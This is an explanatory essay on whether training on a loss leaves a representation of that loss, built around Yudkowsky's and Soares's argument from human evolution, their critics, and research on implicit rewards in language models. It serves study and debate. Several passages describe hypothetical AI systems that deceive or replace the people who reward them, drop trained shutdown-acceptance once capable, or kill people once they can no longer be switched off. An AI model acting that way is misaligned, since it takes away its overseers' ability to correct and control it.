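# Does training on a loss leave a representation of that loss? The argument from human evolution

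## Loss functions, inclusive fitness and the statements of 2022

The argument from human evolution belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their designers intend. Natural selection has always favoured whatever helped the genes of humans and their ancestors to spread, yet people do not live their lives trying to spread their genes. They want good food, sex, company and music, they love their children without thinking about genes, and many use contraception. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, argued from this that training an AI system to score well on some measure does not by itself produce a system that tries to score well on it, and that the difference may appear only in conditions unlike those of training. Critics have disputed both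 the biology and the step from biology to machines.

### Training a model on a score

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Suppose a grower wants a network that can tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. She collects ten thousand photographs and labels each one 1 for ripe or 0 for unripe. For each photograph, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the tomato is ripe. The weights start out random, so the first estimates are useless.

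A loss function is a formula that scores a model's output during training, where lower is better. For a classifier like this one, the loss measures how far the prediction is from the label, according to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. Log loss, a common formula for yes-or-no questions, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If the tomato is ripe, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and an output of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61.

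Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The training program runs a batch of photographs through the network and computes the loss. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would increase or reduce the loss, shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and moves on to the next batch. After enough batches, the loss is close to zero and the network sorts the grower's photographs almost perfectly.

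The loss formula stays in the training program, and the network does not receive it as an input. Some trace of the formula may or may not end up in the weights anyway, but this hardly matters for a tomato sorter, because the grower only wanted correct answers about tomatoes.

Distribution shift, a change between the conditions of training and the conditions of later use, does matter to the grower. Google defines machine learning in terms of useful predictions on new data "drawn from the same distribution" as the training data, and that restriction matters. Suppose every ripe tomato in the ten thousand photographs was red. A network that only measures redness will then have a very low loss, but if the grower takes it to a farm with a variety that stays green when ripe, it will reject good fruit. Redness was a proxy, something that went along with the training objective during training, and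 nothing in the photographs would lead gradient descent to a network that detects ripeness rather than redness.

A classifier only assigns labels, but other systems act. Designers often train these systems with a reward, a score for the agent's behaviour where higher is better. A picking robot might get one point for each ripe tomato in its crate, and the training method (reinforcement learning) would adjust its weights so that the actions that led to many points become more frequent. It begins to make sense to ask what goal such a system has. The robot's goal could be ripe tomatoes, red ones, or the points themselves, and robots with these three goals would behave the same as long as the red tomatoes are the ripe ones and the points are counted correctly.

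### Inclusive fitness

Natural selection occurs when members of a population differ, partly because they carry different variants of the same genes, and variants whose carriers leave more surviving offspring become more common over the generations. This requires no designer or program. An individual can also help spread its variants by helping relatives. For example, a woman who helps her sister raise children helps spread the variants they both inherited from their parents. Biologists use the term inclusive fitness for an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and through relatives, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness measures genetic similarity by descent, and is 1/2 for a child or a full sister and 1/8 for a first cousin. W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in 1964, along with a rule for when selection favors helping kin. In the AI debate it is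 usually called inclusive genetic fitness, or IGF.

In the analogy with machine learning, fitness corresponds to the loss or reward, natural selection to gradient descent, and the human mind to the trained network. The analogy is loose because nobody computes an organism's fitness and feeds the result back to it, and because selection changes the genes that build a brain, whereas gradient descent changes the network itself.

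### Yudkowsky's list

In November 2007, Yudkowsky argued in two essays, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) and *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), that people act on evolved drives without calculating their effect on fitness. On 5 June 2022 he used this argument against a particular view of machine learning in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. He posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared, and introduced it as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". In *July 2022 Newsletter*, Bensinger (2022) told MIRI's readers that the list was meant to explain why AGI looks likely to cause an existential catastrophe and why the existing research community, including MIRI,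 was not succeeding at preventing one.

The preamble limits what the list claims, though the tone makes the limits easy to miss. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He would also accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He claims that the techniques people had in 2022 would fail to align a powerful AGI on the first try that counts, and that there might be no second try.

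The passages on evolution are in the part of the list about technical difficulties, which opens with a parody of an optimistic opponent. This optimist thinks modern machine learning is a genie that grants any wish written as a loss function, given enough computing power, and concludes that we only need to train a huge network on examples of agents doing nice things.

Yudkowsky replies in item 16 that even very hard training on an exact loss "doesn't thereby create an explicit internal representation" of that loss which the AI then keeps pursuing, unchanged, in "distribution-shifted environments". His evidence is that "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness". He adds that this is what happened in "the only case we know about", and that there seem to him to be deep theoretical reasons to expect it again. The reason he sketches is that a limited search finds some solutions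 before others, and he expects the first ones that do reasonably well on the training objective to be pursuing something else.

Inner alignment is the match between the goal a trained system pursues and the objective it was trained on. Outer alignment is the match between that objective and what the designers want. If a grower wants ripe tomatoes but rewards her robot for red ones, the failure is one of outer alignment. If she rewards it for ripe ones and it learns to pursue red ones, the failure is one of inner alignment. Item 16 is about inner alignment. Yudkowsky directs it at a family of proposals he calls naive. They assume that if a designer can compute a loss from some simple concept and optimizes hard enough, the resulting AI will be aligned to exactly that concept.

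"Distribution-shifted" also matters more here than it did in the tomato example. In items 10 to 12 Yudkowsky argues that nobody can train an AI by letting it do lethally dangerous things and grading the results, so it has to be trained in safe conditions and the training has to generalize to dangerous ones. He also counts an increase in the system's intelligence as a drastic shift, because a more capable system has options, and perhaps ways of thinking, that it lacked before. An AI could therefore leave its training distribution even if the world around it stayed the same.

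In item 16, Yudkowsky denies that choosing the loss amounts to choosing the goal. He is not expressing regret that AIs will not want their reward, since he argues in item 18 that an AGI that perfectly pursued its reward signal would also be deadly, because deceiving or replacing the people who give out the reward is one way to get more of it. In item 17 he makes the complaint more general, arguing that the methods of the time act on a system's observable behaviour and offer no general way to put a particular property inside the system or to check that it is there.

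In item 15, Yudkowsky argues that the connection between what people did and what served their fitness broke late in the rise of modern humans. By his rough dates, that rise took 50,000 years, and the arrival of farming about 40,000 years in did not break the connection. It broke during a later burst of technology that included contraception, as people reflected on themselves more and culture shaped them more. He expects AI to follow the same course, with many of the assumptions behind its alignment failing at about the same time after a sharp gain in ability. On this account, an AI's long record of good behaviour is weak evidence that it will keep behaving well, because people also acted in ways that served their fitness for a long time before the connection broke.

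He also anticipates the objection that gradient descent differs from natural selection, for instance in having less of an "information bottleneck". He answers that human evolution is the only observed case of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence, and that people who set it aside are favouring data points where this did not happen. That is a reason to take the case seriously, but it leaves open whether the difference the objector names produced the human result.

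In item 21 he claims that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far", and he tries to explain why. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which raise the loss, and gradient descent corrects the belief. In his words, reality "hits back". Gradient descent doesn't correct a goal that agrees with the loss on every training case but differs from it elsewhere. No photograph in the grower's collection, for example, would count against redness. So when hominids began to apply their minds to new problems, their abilities took them as far as the Moon, but their motives stayed only loosely tied to fitness.

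Yudkowsky calls the human objective inclusive reproductive fitness in item 15, inclusive genetic fitness in item 16, and relative inclusive reproductive fitness in item 21. This variation is slightly awkward because his argument depends on the objective being exact. MIRI later published an edited version of the list with a new preamble, but didn't change the wording of these three items.

### Soares's two posts

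Ten days after the list, on 15 June 2022, Soares (2022) devoted a post, *A central AI alignment problem*, to the line about capabilities and alignment. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, expected some team to eventually build an AI whose skills carried over to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without special training in each. He called this moment the "sharp left turn" and predicted that the system's alignment would not carry over along with its skills.

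He calls evolution the central analogy. Selecting apes for fitness, he writes, "doesn't make the resulting humans optimize mentally for IGF". The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since they were unable to reason about genes. Their descendants gained that ability but did not start eating and mating for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food and told them to calculate fitness instead. He adds in a footnote that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not similarly eager to replace their appetites with explicit maximization of fitness, a contrast one would expect from Yudkowsky's item 21.

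Soares argues against a more sympathetic opponent than Yudkowsky's believer in genies: an invented team called OpenMind, which carefully trains AI systems in video games and simulated worlds. The systems learn to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, don't strip the landscape bare in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as other questions. The team concludes that "simple training suffices". Then the systems suddenly become much more capable, and their trained willingness to accept shutdown breaks down. Soares argues that this happens because systems learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully from many different tasks, but nothing comparable pushes their objectives towards the ones their operators prefer.

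He says in advance that success of OpenMind's kind would not reassure him. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that an enhanced chimpanzee would therefore be more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive once it understood fitness. He admits it is inconvenient that, on his theory, most of the available warning signs have already appeared. The post states his position more than it defends it. He lists some standard replies, including that natural selection did not optimize very intelligently, but declines to debate them, granting only that human designers have a better chance than selection had because they can foresee trouble and adjust.

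Soares (2022) defended the biological premise, at least in part, on 4 October in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a response to people who had told him it was false. One objection he addressed was that humans do care about children, often a great deal, which looks fairly close to caring about fitness. On this view, if selection got that close, perhaps training could get an AI acceptably close to human values.

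Soares replied by separating claims that he thought his critics had conflated. The first is that humans do not literally optimize for IGF and regularly trade it off against other things, which he hoped nobody would dispute. The second, stronger claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include IGF, the future would not be particularly good. He thought this claim was more open to argument but believed it because, he argued, small mismatches between two goals tend to grow when something powerful optimizes for one of them. He mentioned a third claim, that AIs will not by default share the universe with humanity out of a spirit of cooperation, but deferred discussing it. He concluded that love of one's children is compatible with the first claim and does not undermine his use of it.

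In the comments on the post, Shoshannah Tekofsky rejected the premise. She knew people who made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind, and she thought humans were mediocre fitness maximizers whose surroundings had changed too fast for them. Quintin Pope accepted that humans are misaligned with fitness but denied that we can infer much about AI from this. He argued that evolution could act only on the brain's learning process and reward circuitry, and that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness for their values to form around. Gradient descent, he said, acts directly on a network's values and thinking, and the network will presumably have a concept of what humans value.

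## What the claim asserts and how the argument runs

Tekofsky was disputing a fact about people, and Pope the inference from that fact to machines. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares numbered the steps of the argument, but what they wrote in 2022 comes to this:

1. Natural selection optimized humans hard on one exact, simple objective: inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not represent that objective and pursue it.
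3. The cause is general: a limited search finds workable proxies before it finds the objective itself.
4. Gradient descent is a limited search of this kind.
5. Therefore, training an AI on an exact loss function does not by itself produce an AI that pursues that loss under distribution shift.

Critics dispute steps 1 and 2, the claims about humans. Yudkowsky makes both in nearly these words in item 16 of his list, but he gives step 3 only a clause, about the "search ordering" of a bounded optimization process. The tomato-picking robot illustrates what he seems to mean. Early in training its arm flails, and any change to the weights that makes it reach for red things earns points immediately. A change towards wanting points themselves earns nothing until the robot also has some idea of what points are and can plan how to get them. By then, reaching for red things already earns nearly all the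 available points, so training has little left to correct.

Yudkowsky argues for step 4 in items 21 and 22, not in item 16. In item 21 he says he would expect the same pattern from processes like natural selection and gradient descent. In item 22, which MIRI also kept in its edition of the list, he explains why the pattern should favour abilities over goals. He thinks general intelligence has a fairly simple core, so very different searches can find it, but he sees no such core for alignment. Inclusive fitness would have been a simple goal that generalized well, yet selection did not instil it in humans, and he doubts gradient descent has an easier target. Soares made a similar comparison in October 2022, adding that human values are far more complex than fitness and so harder to pass on.

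### What Yudkowsky denies in item 16

An explicit representation is an internal state that stands for the objective and that the system uses to choose its actions. Yudkowsky denies that training produces both an explicit representation of the loss and continued pursuit of that loss in new conditions. This is weaker than denying each, because it leaves open that training produces one without the other.

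Yudkowsky's sentence in item 16 is false only if training produces both a representation of the loss and continued pursuit of it. It is true of a squirrel, which has neither. It is also true of an evolutionary biologist who uses the concept of inclusive fitness every day to decide which experiments to run but doesn't want children, because she represents fitness without pursuing it. Finding a representation of the reward inside a trained model therefore doesn't refute the sentence. A researcher would also have to show that the model pursues the reward and continues to do so in conditions unlike those of training.

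The remaining case, P without R, shows that item 16 doesn't establish a danger by itself. A robot might have no internal representation of ripeness or points, yet have habits that happen to fill the crate with ripe tomatoes on every farm it visits. Item 16 would be true of this robot, but it would still do what its owner wants. Yudkowsky therefore has to deny P separately, as step 5 does. He presumably thinks that habits suited to one set of conditions rarely suit very different ones, and contraception is his main example.

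The word "thereby" in item 16 also limits the claim. Yudkowsky denies that training hard on a loss is enough. He could accept that training plus some further technique would work, though he thinks nobody has such a technique.

### Not guaranteed, unlikely by default, never

Yudkowsky writes that optimization on an exact loss "doesn't produce" optimization for that loss inside the system. Sentences of this form are ambiguous. "Practice doesn't make you a concert pianist" is true, though some people who practise do become one. Let p be the share of training runs, with an exact loss and no special precautions, that produce an AI that pursues that loss in new conditions. Yudkowsky's sentence could mean that success is not guaranteed (p is less than 1), that it is unlikely by default (p is well below one half), or that it never happens (p is 0).

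If human evolution counts as a run of the relevant kind, then one failure shows that p is less than 1. It cannot show that p is 0, because a process that succeeds nine times in ten will still fail on its first trial one time in ten. Suppose someone starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After one failure, Bayes' theorem changes this flat distribution to the density 2(1 − p). The expected value of p falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the probability that p is below one half rises from 50% to 75%. The probability that p is below one tenth is still only 19%. The update is real but modest, and it assumes that evolution and a training run are samples from the same population.

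The argument therefore depends heavily on step 3. A baker can infer little about the next cake from one that fails to rise, but if she finds that it failed because the oven cannot get hot enough, she has learned something about every cake baked in that oven. Similarly, the human case supports a strong conclusion about AI only if Yudkowsky's explanation of it is correct and also applies to gradient descent.

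To refute the naive proposals he attacks in item 16, Yudkowsky needs to show only that training on a loss is not guaranteed to leave a representation of it. To expect that AGI will kill everyone, he needs the stronger claim that such a representation is unlikely by default, along with the claim that designers will not find a remedy in time. He does not need to claim that the representation never arises, and he rejects that view. In the preamble he says that none of the difficulties would be impossible for human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries, and in item 19 he allows that an AI's goal could come to point at something in the outside world by accident. Soares is similarly careful on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he says that the helpfulness of today's AI "probably isn't going to carry over to the future".

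### Sotala's weak and strong versions

How often training misses its objective is a separate question from how far it misses. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, drew this distinction while defending his 2023 post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, in which he argued that selection never had a single target and that people still mostly want what it shaped them to want. A commenter accepted most of the biology but did not see how it weakened the argument about AI. Sotala replied that people read two different claims into that argument, and he admitted that his post had mixed up the two.

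In Sotala's weak version of the argument, a behaviour that evolved because it helped fitness continues after it stops helping, since its original purpose doesn't control it. So if we train an AI to pursue X in one context, we have no particular reason to expect it to pursue X when the context changes enough. Sotala agrees with this version. In the strong version, people now do things completely unrelated to fitness, so we have strong reason to expect an AI to stray so far from X that its behaviour becomes practically unrecognizable.

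Sotala rejects the strong version. He thinks it requires selection to have pushed consistently towards one thing, and modern pursuits such as art to come from new drives. In his view, those pursuits come from old drives whose balance has changed. He concedes that falling birth rates might count as a larger break, but gives more weight to the fact that most people still want children.

The commenter answered that the weak version is the only argument anyone needs, even for a very sharp left turn. The drives to breathe and blink are hardly distinguishable from the behaviour itself, whereas curiosity, altruism and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do. When the facts change, these abstract drives can lead to actions nobody has taken before. For nearly all of history no one could set about eradicating a disease, but people eventually wiped out smallpox from motives that humans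 had always had. An AI could likewise have a drive from the start to make tiny metallic squiggles, and please people only because they were able to switch it off. Once they lost that ability, the same drive would lead it to kill them.

Sotala doubted that new behaviour amounts to new values. He suggested that if an ancient audience heard about people who found a powerful magic against disease, the audience might be surprised at the effort spent on strangers, but it would understand the motive and perhaps cheer.

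The commenter is right that the weak version sets no limit on how far behaviour can move. But the smallpox example helps the pessimists less than it first seems to, because eradicating smallpox kept many children alive, so behaviour that had changed radically still served fitness. The squiggle example does end in disaster, but it starts from a drive that had nothing to do with people's welfare, and the two sides disagree about whether training tends to produce such drives.

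### From a missed objective to a disaster

Step 5 does not mention catastrophe. Soares partly filled that gap in October 2022, when he separated three claims. One, that humans do not maximize fitness, is step 2. Another concerns how bad the outcome would be if an AI valued goodness only as humans value fitness. At the start of the post he says that such a future would "not be particularly good", and by the end he calls it an "omnicatastrophe". He expects small mismatches to grow because the best outcome by some standard usually lies at an extreme, where two standards that agree on ordinary cases tend to disagree. He suggests that parents would go on loving children who had given up their genomes for silicon, even though that love would no longer serve genetic fitness.

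He also considers the reply that selection cannot want anything, so it makes no sense to ask whether it "wanted" many descendants or many copies of a genome. He agrees but is not reassured, because an AI might likewise see human wishes as too incoherent to count as clear goals, and it need not care about them even if they were clear.

Soares uses his remaining claim, that niceness does not arise by default, to answer an objection. Some people had told him that an AI with odd goals would still have to deal with other intelligent creatures, who would treat it better if they could trust it. They argued that similar pressures made humans fair and honest, and might do the same for AI. Soares called this wishful thinking about where human niceness comes from.

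In an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith challenges the step from a flawed goal to disaster. He grants that a superintelligence that optimizes extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals will leave a world of almost no value to us. But he thinks designers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse chances to seize power, and that this leaves more room for error. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they are reliable enough to use. An AI's reasons for refusing to go rogue could be similarly strange, provided that it does refuse in the dangerous situations it meets. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this with AIs smarter than humans. He and Soares disagree about whether an AI's motives have to be exactly right, and the example of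 human evolution has little bearing on that.

### The argument in 2025

The book gives the argument from evolution in its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". The title reflects a change in the claim since 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote about a representation of the loss function. In 2025 he and Soares write about what an AI will want, a simpler claim meant for general readers. It also avoids the problem of the robot with good habits.

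*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* (2025), part of the book's online companion, expands on step 3 with the example of a squirrel that hoards nuts. To store food as part of a plan to survive the winter, mate in spring and pass on its genes, a squirrel would need a brain that understands winter, eating and mating and how they are connected. The squirrel's ancestors had to survive many winters before any such brain existed, and selection came across an urge to hoard, which was enough for them to do so. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* explains human taste in the same way, since it was easier for genes to connect an existing reward system to sweetness than to the concept of nutrition. It says that gradient descent likewise tends to favour whatever most easily makes behaviour more useful at once.

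Yudkowsky and Soares still describe passing on genes as a "single, unified objective", but they grant in a footnote that natural selection is "not a particularly simple or unified process". They do not say how this concession on step 1 affects their argument.

They concede more on step 4. In 2022 Yudkowsky expected readers to "rationalize" their way out of the analogy by pointing to selection's information bottleneck. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), also in the companion, he and Soares call that bottleneck the most important difference they know of. The information accumulated by selection had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, and it grew by only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters with every batch of text.

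They draw a pessimistic conclusion from this, which supplies part of the argument about niceness that Soares had put off. They argue that a small genome has no room for a complete guide to lying, so selection sometimes took the shortcut of building creatures that really do care about honesty and friendship. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it has less need of the shortcut. This may well be right, but the more the two processes differ, the less we can infer from the human result about what gradient descent will do. On their account, the two processes are still alike in that both blindly adjust a system's insides to get the outward behaviour they select for.

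Critics and supporters disagree about how much the book rests on the analogy. The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* treats it as the book's main argument that current alignment methods will fail. On a more charitable reading, evolution shows only that the link between training and wants is complicated, which is the "not guaranteed" conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares then get to "unlikely" by arguing separately that some complications will stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. They say in the chapter that the situation would be different if every complication showed up early and had an easy solution.

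Evolution is no longer their only example. In the companion they also point to chatbots that flatter their users, sometimes to the point of feeding a psychosis. They compare this to the squirrel's urge to hoard, as a basic drive that training happened to favour, but they also say that models are learning to do whatever makes people press the thumbs-up button. If the thumbs-up was the reward, a model that pursues it is pursuing what it was trained on, and only the drive to flatter would be an example of step 5.

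## Ways a trained system can carry its objective

To tell whether a flattering chatbot has a drive to flatter or is pursuing the thumbs-up, we need a clearer idea of what pursuing a thumbs-up would involve. A system can stand in at least four relations to an objective:

1. It encodes the objective implicitly. An observer can recover information about the objective from the system's behaviour or weights, though the system does not consult it as a goal.
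2. It knows about the objective. It has information about what the objective is, or how well it is doing, and can draw on this in some tasks.
3. It uses an explicit representation of the objective to choose. Some internal state stands for the objective, and the system picks actions partly by how well they serve it.
4. It values the objective for its own sake. It favours the objective even when this brings nothing else that it wants.

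Yudkowsky's item 16 is about using and valuing, so an AI that merely encoded its loss or knew about it would not refute him.

### A thermostat, a chess program, a student and a biologist

An old wall thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it cools. At 20 degrees the strip touches a contact and the boiler starts. The bend carries information about the room's temperature, in the sense that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) applies to thermometers. Someone who watched the boiler could also work out the target, but no part of the device stands for 20 degrees. The target depends on the gap between the strip and the contact. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes such cases as executing a rule without representing it, and gives the example of a rubber band, which stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. A thermostat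 with a dial is a harder case because it makes minimal use of a representation. The dial's position stands for 20 degrees and helps determine when the boiler starts.

A traditional chess program gives each position a score, with perhaps nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. It looks several moves ahead and plays the move that leads to the best score. If a programmer sets the queen's value to zero, the program will start giving queens away. So the program uses an explicit representation of the score, and in a thin sense it values the score for its own sake, since it doesn't use the score as a means to any other goal. The programmer chose the score as a proxy for winning games.

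The same program can also carry another objective that is only implicit. Cummins discusses a story of Daniel Dennett's in which a designer said that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program represented that idea. Cummins suggests that the program might check moves by its weaker pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds none acceptable. If its test for an acceptable move favours aggression, few moves will pass early in the game, and it will keep turning to the queen too soon.

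He also compares some implicit information to driving directions. "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" will get a visitor to his house without giving the address, but only on those streets and only while the car stays where it is. If the owner drives it away, the visitor may end up in the wrong place. A visitor with the address could find another route. How an AI carries its objective matters partly because an implicit encoding may depend on features of the training conditions that later change.

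A student may know that the examiners give two marks for working and one for the answer, but write exactly as she would have anyway because she enjoys chemistry. Or she may use that knowledge and spend the last ten minutes adding working to answers she has already finished. Even then, she may want the marks only to get into university. In that case she would stop trying for them if the university gave her an unconditional place before the exam, so she doesn't value them for their own sake.

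A biologist who wants only two children has the first two relations without the others. Her wish for children carries some information about what selection favoured in her ancestors, and she understands inclusive fitness. But when she and her partner decide to stop at two, they think about money, sleep and her job. If a clinic told her that donating eggs would give her ten more genetic descendants, she could refuse without feeling any loss.

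### Why a network need not compute its loss

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into two parts. The first turns the tokens into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers. The second turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. This whole calculation is called the forward pass, and it runs each time someone uses the model.

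During training, after the model makes its prediction, a separate step computes the log loss from the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model had not seen that token when it made the prediction. In reinforcement learning, a separate program scores the finished answer, for instance by running tests on code. When people use the trained model, there is usually no label or score.

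The tomato sorter shows how little of the loss formula has to reach the weights. The training program adjusts the weights using only the slope of the loss. If the sorter outputs 0.9 for a ripe tomato, the slope with respect to the network's last internal score is the output minus the label, 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The program uses this number to raise the output slightly and then discards it. If the grower had used the squared difference between output and label as her loss, the slopes would have been different. But both formulas are lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities, so a network that has learned those probabilities could have been trained with either.

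A network may still compute something related to its loss if doing so improves its outputs. For example, a model solving a long problem could benefit from estimating whether its current approach will succeed. The structure of training does not rule this out, so experiments are needed to determine whether a given model makes such an estimate.

### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents will not mainly want reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He adds that such an agent need not contain an explicit representation of reward.

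Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people, and he proposes "cognition-updater" as a replacement. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot does this, it is processing rubbish, bins and the movements of its arm, so training strengthens those patterns. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could now press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of updates. If the robot is clever and cares about tidying, it also has a reason not to press the button, because it can foresee that doing so would make it care about buttons and stop tidying.

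Turner gives human evolution as a counterexample to an objection some readers would raise, that training selects agents that get high reward and so must favour agents that want it. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever always goes with it, as redness went with ripeness in the grower's photographs.

Theorems show that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems rely on conditions that real agents do not meet. If they applied to people, he says, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a highly rewarding drug available there. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, so real agents will not explore this way.

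Turner agrees with Yudkowsky up to this point and extends the argument to loss functions, which he says also just reshape the network. But his conclusions are less pessimistic. Yudkowsky inferred that designers cannot install a goal by writing down a loss, while Turner infers that they can stop searching for a reward that would be safe to maximize, since the AI will not maximize it, and should work out which rewards will build good motives. He also sees no reason to expect wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, unless someone can explain how training would produce it. Turner's conclusion is good news if Yudkowsky is right that an AI that perfectly pursued its reward would be deadly. They still disagree about how well designers can predict and shape the motives that training does produce, and Turner's argument about reward does not settle that.

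In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without having it plan. A LessWrong question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, includes an objection from the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A system that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward uses a representation of reward, much as the chess program uses its score.

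A more serious problem, I would say for Turner's robot story in particular, is the order of events.

Turner assumes that an agent learns about reward late, after training has given it other motives. But a language model learns about reward from its pretraining text, before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning may be able to strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse this case.

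### Recovering a reward by comparing two policies

Implicit encoding has an exact form in one common way of training language models. A policy is the set of probabilities that a model gives to possible answers. Designers start with a reference policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and train it to get more reward r without moving too far from where it began. For a prompt x, they look for the policy π that maximizes the average, over the answers y that π produces, of

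r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily the designers penalize this divergence.

To find the best policy, multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divide by a number Z(x) that makes the results add up to 1:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

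Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r into the quantity the designers maximize gives β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, each with a reference probability of 0.5. The first earns a reward of 1, the second earns 0, and β is 1. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward/β) gives about 1.36 and 0.5. Dividing by their sum, 1.86, gives new probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The logarithms of their ratios to 0.5 are about 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by 1, just as the rewards do. Rewards of 101 and 100 would have produced the same policy, because dividing by Z(x) cancels any reward term that depends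 only on the prompt. Rewards of 10 and 0 with a β of 10 would also have produced it.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this relation in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* to simplify training on human preferences. The usual preference model depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so the unknown term β ln Z(x) cancels, and designers can train the language model without first building a separate reward model.

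This is true in a limited sense. When a coin that lands heads 73% of the time is compared with a fair coin, the same formula, with β equal to 1, gives heads a reward 1 higher than tails. The biased coin is the best policy for that reward, but it does not use any reward to determine how it lands. The formula gives some reward for any two policies that assign positive probability to the same answers, whatever caused them to differ. An observer who has both policies can calculate this reward, but the trained model need not do so. If training stopped short of the best policy, the calculated reward may not match the one the designers used.

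An experiment by Razin and colleagues illustrates the gap between encoding an objective and acting on it. They trained a language model, Pythia-1B, on graphs paired with proposed Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. The log ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's identified the correct cycle in 99.3% of test pairs, but the trained model never generated a correct one. Training can raise the probability of a correct answer from one in a trillion to three in a trillion, which clearly changes the log ratio but still leaves the model extremely unlikely to produce that answer.

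They also compared these implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which have an added output that computes a score from the network's hidden representation. Even with the same data, loss and starting model, the implicit rewards relied more on the particular words in an answer and performed worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit rewards performed as well as the explicit models, or better.

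A reward can be recovered from a model that was never trained on one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, proved that a reward can be calculated from the scores of any language model trained to predict the next token. For a complete answer, this reward equals a constant times the logarithm of the answer's probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In their experiments, it sometimes worked better for judging answers than reward models trained on human preferences. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) recovers a reward for each token from a model trained only to copy good answers, then uses it to train the model further. Since a reward can be extracted from a model trained only to imitate, extracting one is poor evidence that the model has that reward as a goal.

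In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) aim to verify what language models are really trying to achieve. They trained a model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Then they compared its answers with those of the original model and inferred a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain the difference. The distribution narrowed as they added data. When they trained the original model on the average inferred reward, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the true reward. The method therefore recovered a usable reward, which would help an auditor who did not know how a company had trained its model. But the method uses only the model's outputs, so a model with polite habits and no concept of toxicity could give the same result.

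### One training history, many objectives

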